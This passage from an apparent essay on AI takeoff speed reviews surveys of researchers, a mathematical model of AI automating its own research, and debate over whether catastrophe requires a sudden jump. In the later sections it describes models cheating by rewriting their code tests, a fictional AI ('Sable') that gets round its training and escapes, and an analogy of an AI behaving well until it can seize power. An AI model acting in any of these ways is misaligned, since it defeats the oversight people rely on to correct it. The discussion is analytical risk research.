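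Oddly, respondents thought a tenfold speedup in technological progress within thirty years was more likely than AI becoming vastly better than people. They may have thought that huge numbers of roughly human-level machines could speed up research without any being superintelligent, which is close to Bengio's argument about copies. Or the difference may come from the wording of the questions.

Their answers to a question about the past suggest a reason for their caution. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen half as much. Halving researchers' effort was one of the two changes they thought would have mattered least. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would multiply research effort without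 increasing the supply of computers, so these answers suggest it would run short of computing power. They are weak evidence, though, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey, and the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved thirteen years closer. Their answers about what would happen afterwards did not change. This is some of the best evidence that researchers treat timelines and takeoff speed as separate questions. A sceptic could reply that people who haven't thought much about takeoff keep picking round numbers such as 10% and 20% whatever happens. That might explain why the answers didn't change, but it would also mean that researchers' concern about AI had little to do with any considered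 view of takeoff.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey also summarised Russell's argument that a machine with the wrong objective would push everything that objective leaves out to extremes. Of 1,322 respondents, 54% called the problem he describes very important or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

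The surveyed researchers, as a group, did not share the signatories' view that AI should slow down. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, AI Impacts asked 675 of them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one, and the rest the current speed. The signatories are not a representative sample of their profession, though the two groups overlap a little. Bengio, who signed the letter, is also one of the survey respondents who agreed to be named.

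Critics of these surveys usually point to their low response rates. Researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the invitation, which would make respondents more worried than the profession as a whole. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and paying people $50 to take part. It also checked for differences by seniority, and found that researchers with more than a thousand citations were less likely to respond but about as worried as other respondents when they did.

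A more serious problem is that the answers depend on wording. People asked when machines could do all *occupations* gave a date about seventy years later than people asked when machines could do all *tasks*, although the two are nearly the same thing. If so small a change can move a timeline that far, the difference between 10% and 20% for takeoff deserves little weight. The surveys are better evidence that researchers disagree widely, and that many take the possibility of a rapid explosion seriously without expecting it.

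AI Impacts collected a fourth set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in Hungarian, gives a sample of 1,580 researchers and a response rate of about 10%. On the broadest question about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the median answer had risen from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds researchers to survey through conferences where those companies now publish less.

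A more recent but much smaller poll suggests that researchers are divided about self-improvement. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% said that AI could already help build better versions of itself with little human involvement. Another 21% expected this within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. These answers are so far apart that the respondents were probably not all picturing the same thing. Just over half thought, as Russell does, that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

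### Interviews about automated AI research

Surveys seldom record why people answer as they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four others had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

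Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said automated research would make every other danger worse by speeding up progress on everything, including whatever they already feared. In 17, they said AI might develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six people worried that whoever automated research first could get so far ahead that nobody would catch up, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

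The interviewees largely agreed on the early stages. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at programming, then to take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally to run whole projects by itself. Their predictions diverged after that. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 interviews, interviewees doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, most often citing a shortage of computing power and sometimes of data.

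Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought ideas would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Language models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and valuable ideas are atypical. If the student is right, AI could run ten thousand experiments a day and still depend on people to choose which ones are worth running.

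Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through step-by-step improvement. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, and thought some of these would take new concepts to overcome. Company staff regularly discussed AI self-improvement, with their managers' encouragement. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor in China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away or impossible.

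Company researchers explained the difference by saying that they had watched objections fail one after another, while academics were too far from the newest systems to have seen this. More sceptical participants replied that AI companies depend on investors, who reward large promises, and that the academics who leave universities to join these companies already believe in rapid progress. The explanations are compatible, since company staff may know more about what the systems can do and also have stronger reasons to exaggerate future progress.

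Most outside researchers are academics. In these interviews, the idea of an intelligence explosion was less common in university departments than in AI companies, where rationalist arguments have long circulated among the staff. This suggests that studying AI closely does not by itself lead people to expect an intelligence explosion.

Secrecy could also affect how sudden automated research looks. In their summary, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. The figure is lower in their more detailed breakdown, where 10 of the 20 people who answered clearly expected this and another six gave mixed answers. Those who expected secrecy said that a company would gain more from using such a system than from selling access to it. Others doubted that any company could afford to withhold its best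 systems, because it has to keep showing investors new products and growing revenue.

The interviewees were divided over red lines like the one agreed in Beijing. Some doubted that anyone could define such a line precisely. A forecasting researcher said that a precise threshold, such as a test score, gradually stops matching the danger it is supposed to represent, while a vague one such as "self-improvement" is hard to enforce. A company researcher thought that automating research with AI might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have stopped useful work for nothing. Several preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research AI was doing.

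The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random. They found seven by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, partly from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers in Berkeley that also funded the study. People who write about automated research, or who know people in AI safety, are likely to think it matters.

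The analysis also has weaknesses. Severin Field alone worked out the themes and sorted the interviews into them, so there is no check on whether someone else would have sorted them the same way. An AI system, Claude, classified participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining *exponential* growth, a weaker condition than growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so some of those who accepted the idea may have had something fairly gradual in mind.

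The contrast between universities and companies is based on very few people, and five of the nine academics were doctoral students. One of the three professors saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. A researcher at a leading company, however, objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected something "much more gradual".

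## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding itself up

Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to take over a growing share of AI research, but they disagreed about whether progress would then keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, argued in September 2026 that it could. Their supplement contains a small mathematical model that makes the argument's assumptions fairly easy to see.

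They focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and working methods behind an AI system. Software can improve without waiting for new chips or factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier, similar analysis, points out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking hardware. Those proposals would miss much of an acceleration that needed no new hardware.

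### From more researchers to better AI

The argument begins with the size of the research workforce. Once an AI system can do an expert researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text, often a single word. In one test of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's working day:

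10^13 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic because models often give better answers when they generate more text first. But even if an expert-level system needed a hundred times as many tokens, OpenAI could still run 200,000 of them, while the leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

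This workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Older technologies also helped improve themselves. Faster computers helped engineers design faster chips, for example, but people still did most of the work. As AI does more of the research, each improvement in AI speeds up more of it. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and much of that came from better software. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, even today's pace of improvement would multiply the workforce by a hundred within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

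### What *r* measures

A hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress by less than a hundred times if each new idea is harder to find than the last. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure how the gain from more researchers balances against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. With an *r* of 1.4, the extra researchers eventually produce another 1.4 doublings, more than the single doubling that made them possible, so each round of improvement is bigger than the last, whereas with an *r* of 0.8 each round is smaller.

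Chan and colleagues write the model as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is software quality and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. That is the same as saying that *r*, which equals λ ÷ β, is above 1.

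The numbers come from an earlier study by Ho and Whitfill, who used the history of three areas of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would reach ten times today's pace after 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

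The curve has no jump because the growth rate depends only on how good the software already is, which changes gradually. In this example, progress takes about a year to reach three times today's pace and another five months to pass ten times. By then software is about 500 times better than at the start, compared with about 14 times if the pace had stayed constant.

But the model starts when AI already does all the research, and how smoothly progress goes also depends on what happens before then. If the last few essential tasks all became automatic in the same month, an AI workforce of millions would arrive at once. Taken literally, the equation implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues avoid this implausible result by starting their example at today's pace.

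The result is sensitive to *r*. With β held at about 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the same method gives these figures:

| *r* | Fifth doubling takes | Ninth doubling takes | Ten times today's pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 months | 13.6 months | never |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | never |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 1.5 months | about 31 months |
| 1.39 | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | about 17 months |
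| 1.9 | 11 days | 1 day | about 9 months |

Even in the top row, software keeps improving. An *r* below 1 means that the acceleration fades, not that progress stops.

The historical data don't show which row is right. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three areas of research are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which there would be no acceleration. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. The estimates also exclude most improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, so the true *r* could be higher.

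The most worrying problem is that computing power grew quickly over the same years. Some software ideas work well only on big computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. So some of the progress that seems to come from clever research may come from more hardware, and *r* would be lower if hardware stopped growing.

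The average λ of 1.40 looks like a symptom of this. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. In the standard economic model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Chan and colleagues also list this duplication among the things that could slow an explosion. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, reaching ten times today's pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, *r* is just under 1 and progress never accelerates.

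### Whether ideas run out

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a careful case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper he first circulated in 2022. He argues that the claim of sustained acceleration is extraordinary and that its supporters haven't produced the evidence it needs. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

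The chip industry is a less discouraging example than it seems, though. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, which gives an *r* of about 5. Chips did not do the research, so companies had to hire people, and progress didn't explode. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for AI software because it measures effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as staff. Still, ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1.

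Thorstad can fairly answer that nothing guarantees a constant *r*. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are. Their example requires *r* to stay at 1.39 while software improves about 500-fold. A researcher who expects today's methods to yield only another tenfold improvement can accept their estimate of *r* and still reject their conclusion.

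Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in their ratings. Ord shows that this is hard to interpret because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain makes a player's odds of beating a given opponent about ten times better, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, and Thorstad's evidence counts strongly against an explosion only if the logarithmic scale is the one that matters for research.

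### Computing power and data

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a software explosion has to manage with roughly the computers that already exist. Whether that stops it depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A restaurant with one oven can't serve ten times as many customers by hiring ten times as many cooks. Suppose research works like this:

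amount of research = 2*KL* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

Here *K* is computing power and *L* is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. Raising *L* to 1,000 while *K* stays at 1 raises the amount of research only from 1 to just under 2, so an intelligence explosion would stop almost immediately.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether AI companies can make up for a shortage of computing power with more researchers, and vice versa, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The answer depended on how they counted computing power. When they used the total available for research, computing power and researchers looked like substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, the two looked like complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other.

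The pessimistic result assumes that a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction, say 1%, of the size of the model it is meant to improve. A company whose research computers can run 100 such experiments at once will still be able to run only 100 after it doubles the efficiency of its software, because it will use the gain to make its main model more powerful, and the experiments have to grow with it. One of Forethought's replies is that more efficient algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need in the past. That is true, but those algorithms have also made the leading models more powerful, which weakens the reply.

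A better reply is that researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this. The transformer is again a difficult case for this reply, since a researcher who had tested it only on a small scale could have thought it barely useful. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that only more data will settle the question. That is hard to dispute, because the figures cover four companies over ten years, and hardware and staff grew together during that time.

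They are less convincing when they argue from the opposite case. Progress would surely slow down a great deal if companies had a tenth as many researchers, they say, so a much larger workforce could make a substantial difference. But losing part of a necessary input can slow progress far more than adding to it speeds progress up. Under the restaurant formula, a tenth as many researchers would cut progress to 18% of the original pace, while ten times as many would less than double it.

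Data could run short too. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Models that learn from their own successes and failures, as they already do in mathematics and programming, avoid this problem. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can make a change, train a small model and see whether the change helped. It mostly doesn't suit biology, where the speed of cellular processes limits how fast experiments can run.

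An intelligence explosion might therefore produce a system with uneven abilities. Ord points out that a system with unlimited computing power could still be poor at work that nobody has a clear way to score. It might be far better than any person at speeding up computer code but no better than an average lawyer at judging how a court would react to an argument.

### The tasks left for people

Automation speeds up a job only as much as the remaining human work allows. If people still have to do a share *h* of the research at their old pace, and AI does the rest instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is

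1 ÷ *h*

If people still do a fifth of the work, research can go at most five times faster, and if they do a twentieth, at most twenty times faster. An AI company that had automated 90% of its research could still fall short of the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' example, because its AI would take some time to do its share of the work.

The limit moves if *h* keeps shrinking. In July 2026, Davidson and three economists modelled hardware and software together and found that an explosion was possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if automation advanced fast enough. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

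The most likely candidate is judgement about what is worth doing and whether a result is good. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and Chan and colleagues give counterexamples. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference, though workshops are often easier to get into than the conference itself. In some situations, AI has also been better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. This counts against the doctoral student's argument that valuable ideas are too unusual for a language model to recognise, but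 doesn't refute it, because picking the better of two proposals is easier than coming up with a good one.

Forecasts of full automation often extend a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI can complete. That length has been doubling about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months. But the measure covers only particular kinds of computer work. Ord notes that even an infinite score would mean only that a system never failed at tasks of those kinds, however long they were. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

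### How long each round takes

A small part of the model makes no physical sense. If each doubling forever took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software would become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord's paper is mainly about what growth of this kind would require.

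The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple version of the problem in 1985. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years and AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. After the first doubling the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The waits add up to four years, by which time the computers are infinitely fast:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

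Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of the loop the generation time. In Solomonoff's example, the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Vertical growth requires this, and Ord proves that when it happens, even small improvements in each round can be enough for vertical growth.

He thinks it very likely that real generation times have a minimum. A system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and designing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quick improvement loops change only a small part of the whole, so they would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

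If AI researchers got better only when a new model arrived every three months, and the rest of Chan and colleagues' numbers stayed the same, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 27 months instead of 17. This delay wouldn't prevent an explosion as they define it. Growth would no longer head for infinity, but it would still get faster with every generation.

Companies could shorten the wait by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to finish training sooner. Forethought considers these workarounds plausible, while Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how much they can help. Both involve trade-offs. For example, a company that uses an efficiency gain to train the same model in half the time can't also use it to train a model twice as powerful.

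Ord thinks an explosion that meets such limits could plausibly go through four stages. Progress would start at a human pace, then accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once that time can fall no further, progress would settle at a constant but much higher growth rate, then level off as the possible improvements run out. Growth accelerates only in the second stage, so an *r* measured then would be a poor guide to what came later.

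For that reason he doubts that anyone could tell from a few months of measurements whether an explosion would continue. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against taking too much comfort from the mathematics, because if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

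### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of machine reasoning, rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity a machine could increase. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argues that a mind is only as capable as its surroundings allow. He wrote that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and that a brilliant person born ten thousand years ago would not have invented calculus. He also argued that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions built over many generations. In Chollet's view, science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet it uses vastly more people and money than a century ago and, by his estimate, advances at about the same speed.

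This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's program that rewrites itself in a basement, and Hanson made a similar one when he compared a mind to New York. It is weaker against Chan and colleagues, whose millions of AI researchers would have the company's computers, the published literature and one another's results, and so would resemble an institution more than a single mind. The record of science is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the world's supply of trained scientists has never grown a hundredfold in a year or two. Both sides therefore have little evidence, and economists have checked the models behind *r* only against growth of a few per cent a year.

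Chollet has a stronger argument about what the models measure. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that has mastered many tasks after enormous amounts of training may not be very intelligent. Ord cites this definition and raises a related objection to the economists' models. In many of them, better software means more AI workers for the same money, so the models describe an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence.

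Ord treats such models as a lower limit because a company could also work on making the workers cleverer. If many mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, cleverer workers would contribute more than the models account for, and progress could be faster than predicted. But it is just as possible that the mediocre researchers would soon run out of useful things to do and that nobody knows how to produce a brilliant one.

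### How far automation has got

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show AI's share of the company's approved code rising from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times faster if people did the rest at their old pace.

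OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers March to October, estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. Success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are more modest than OpenAI's claim in September that its systems could often do research tasks lasting several days, perhaps because people were directing the systems on those longer tasks.

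The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They completed 79% of the tasks in monitoring a training run, 35% of those in starting one, and 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI calls the pattern "jagged" and says that people remain central. Such uneven results are what one would expect if some tasks delay the rest.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who would rather lose 40% of the team than the agents thinks that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without, which would make each person at least about 1.7 times as productive. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so this is better evidence of enthusiasm than of speed. The researchers'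 use of AI was consistent with that enthusiasm. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% from September.

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Drawing on their work, Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not reached this threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

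Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In 2026 he estimated that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to cause an explosion, which fits the modest gains in speed that the companies' own figures imply. But about two to three doublings in the loop's strength would close that gap, and this could happen by 2028. The forecast therefore depends on how fast the loop is strengthening, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

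The most recent evidence is OpenAI's rating of its newest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, places GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that the company rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released with Astra, below that level. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 earlier in the year, it reported that no version reached "High". The company described Astra as the first model at that level it had released to the public, which leaves open whether it had already been using one internally.

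When OpenAI set its levels in 2025, it defined "High" as a model that helps every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It defined the next level, "Critical", as fully automated AI research, one sign of which would be progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI has not said that Astra does anything like that.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists the five tests behind the rating, including finding out why an experiment failed, speeding up the training of a small language model and improving a model someone else has trained. Astra made a very large jump on the training-speed test. Yet it was about level with Anthropic's best model on a broad index of ability kept by the research group Epoch AI, and thezvi couldn't tell from OpenAI's own version of the index whether progress was above its earlier trend. If AI were already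 speeding up its own development a great deal, the effect should show up in an index of this kind.

All these calculations also assume that companies keep going as fast as they can, but this autumn OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems for a time and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The pause was brief, but the faster research moves, the more progress a company loses in a pause of the same length. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a company that paused for five weeks would fall behind a rival that carried on by about a year of progress at today's pace.

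## Whether the danger requires a sudden jump

An intelligence explosion might never start, or it might proceed smoothly, and AI could still end up far more capable than people. Whether that would be as dangerous as a sudden jump depends on where the jump enters the argument. The case for catastrophe runs roughly like this:

1. People will build AI that is better than they are at nearly everything that brings power, such as research, planning and persuasion.
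2. They will not know how to give it the goals they want it to have.
3. AI with the wrong goals will try to gain resources and stop people from switching it off.
4. People will not notice and correct the mistake in time.
5. The AI will be able to overpower everyone who opposes it.
6. People will therefore lose control of their future for good, and may all die.

The first three steps don't depend on speed. AI that improved a little every day for forty years would still surpass people eventually, and Russell's argument about wrong objectives applies at any pace. A jump matters to the claims that people can't correct the mistake and that AI can overpower them. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) makes a similar point about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book assumes a jump, which Adamczewski calls crucial to its claims that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage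 and that people can't learn to control AI by trial and error.

### How the arguments changed

Adamczewski, who did this work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noticed that newer arguments had dropped parts of Bostrom's. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a jump, but they still argued that humans could lose control of the future to AI with the wrong goals, even if it developed gradually. Other writers worried less about the AI's goals than about people misusing it, or about AI making war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski wanted people who prioritized AI to say which argument had persuaded them.

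Some of the newer worries depend more on a sudden jump than they seem to. A reader of Adamczewski's essay pointed out that countries enter an arms race because they expect whoever is first to gain a sudden advantage. But governments only have to believe a jump is coming to start racing, so two of them could race even if the takeoff turns out to be gradual.

When people change their argument but keep their conclusion, an outsider may suspect that they would have believed it anyway. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* considers three explanations for the shift. The first is that critics misread the original arguments, or that proponents overemphasised parts of them, in which case little has changed. The post treats the other two as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* favours a version of the first explanation, that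 people had failed to distinguish sudden progress from progress that is fast but continuous. This fits Good better than Yudkowsky, who did describe one project leaving the rest of the world behind within days.

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, thought people had accepted the classic arguments with far too little scrutiny. He explained why in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He mainly criticised the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single AI far more capable than people appears in a world otherwise much like today's. If AI improves smoothly, many systems of varying ability will already be in use by then, and people will have seen milder versions of whatever goes wrong.

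Garfinkel also doubted that engineers would build a highly capable machine first and discover its goals afterwards, since they usually develop ability and goals together. Customers would not buy a cleaning robot that threw out tax papers with the rubbish, so its makers would have to teach it the difference before they could sell it. Language models fit this argument less well, because companies train them to behave well largely after they have gained much of their ability. But companies do most of that training before they release a model, so the pressure Garfinkel described still exists.

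He warned effective altruists that if they had missed problems in the classic arguments for years, they might be missing problems in the newer ones too. But Hear This Idea (2023), another podcast, introduced him as someone who takes existential risk from AI seriously while criticising much of the case for it.

### Learning by trial and error

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" of controlling superintelligence. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine and herself a rationalist, objected in *More Was Possible* (2025) that this follows only if there is a sudden jump. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she argued, engineers can practise on systems much like the dangerous one. She noted that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost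 no time, but it had already spent a good while in between.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call rapid self-improvement fairly likely but say their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better until it surpasses people. "It doesn’t matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly," they write. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Harms (2025) adds that the book's disaster story deliberately leaves out an intelligence explosion. In the story, an AI called Sable takes control while it still can't improve itself much, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost.

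Collier replied in the comments that her original description of the book's position was too extreme, but that the book still needed a radical discontinuity. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night, using several new techniques. It works out how to get round its training and escape, which no earlier model could do. Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the authors based the overnight run on OpenAI's o3 model, and that the field regularly advances in steps of this size.

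Harms and Collier are partly arguing about different things. The Sable story shows how AI could take over without recursive self-improvement. But the story still includes a sudden jump in the ability that matters most, getting past safeguards, because those that worked on every earlier model fail overnight.

Bensinger has a better argument, which works even if AI ability never jumps. He imagines a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. Suppose a coup takes a thousand soldiers. A disloyal general has every reason to behave well until day 1,000, when he can stage the coup, though his army has grown by only 0.1% since the day before. The ruler's earlier tests of the general don't reliably show what he will do then.

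The analogy assumes that the general knows exactly when he can win and never gives himself away. Companies train many models, and some would probably misjudge their chances and act too early. Today's models already cheat in ways their makers can catch, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check their code. Harms accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but he compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they would have only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone.

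Some invented numbers show how much practice could help. Suppose AI gets from today's level to vastly superhuman in 20 steps, and safeguards have a 10% chance of failing at each. The chance that they fail at least once is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If all 20 steps happen at once, people face that whole risk with no chance to repair anything. Now suppose the steps come one at a time and AI can't take over during the first 15. People survive the early failures and fix them, so only a failure in the last five steps is fatal:

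1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If they have also learned enough to halve the failure rate, the risk falls to 23%. Smooth progress can therefore remove most of the danger and still leave a risk far higher than people would accept from an aircraft.

The benefit of a slow takeoff depends on whether early repairs fix the underlying problems. Bensinger thinks they mostly don't, because companies find a superficial patch for each failure and carry on. He compares the extra time to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

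The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, is more hopeful. In a passage Bensinger quotes from his review of the book, he argues that people won't have to control a vastly superhuman AI by themselves. They will first have to control AI slightly less capable than they are, then use it to help control the next system, and so on. Bensinger replies that an AI too limited to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably also too limited to solve the problem.

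Bensinger had thought MacAskill favoured racing towards superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he wants to slow an intelligence explosion down and puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10%. He asked how anyone could be confident that all safety work would fall short, including work done with AI's help or in any extra time people gained.

A jump would defeat his argument, since it would leave no extra time and no useful AI helpers. Without a jump, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the problem is too hard even for people who have both the time and the helpers. In his review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone, but he finds the step from there to the book's unqualified title dubious. Even Harms concedes the book doesn't prove that everyone would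 certainly die.

### One AI against everyone

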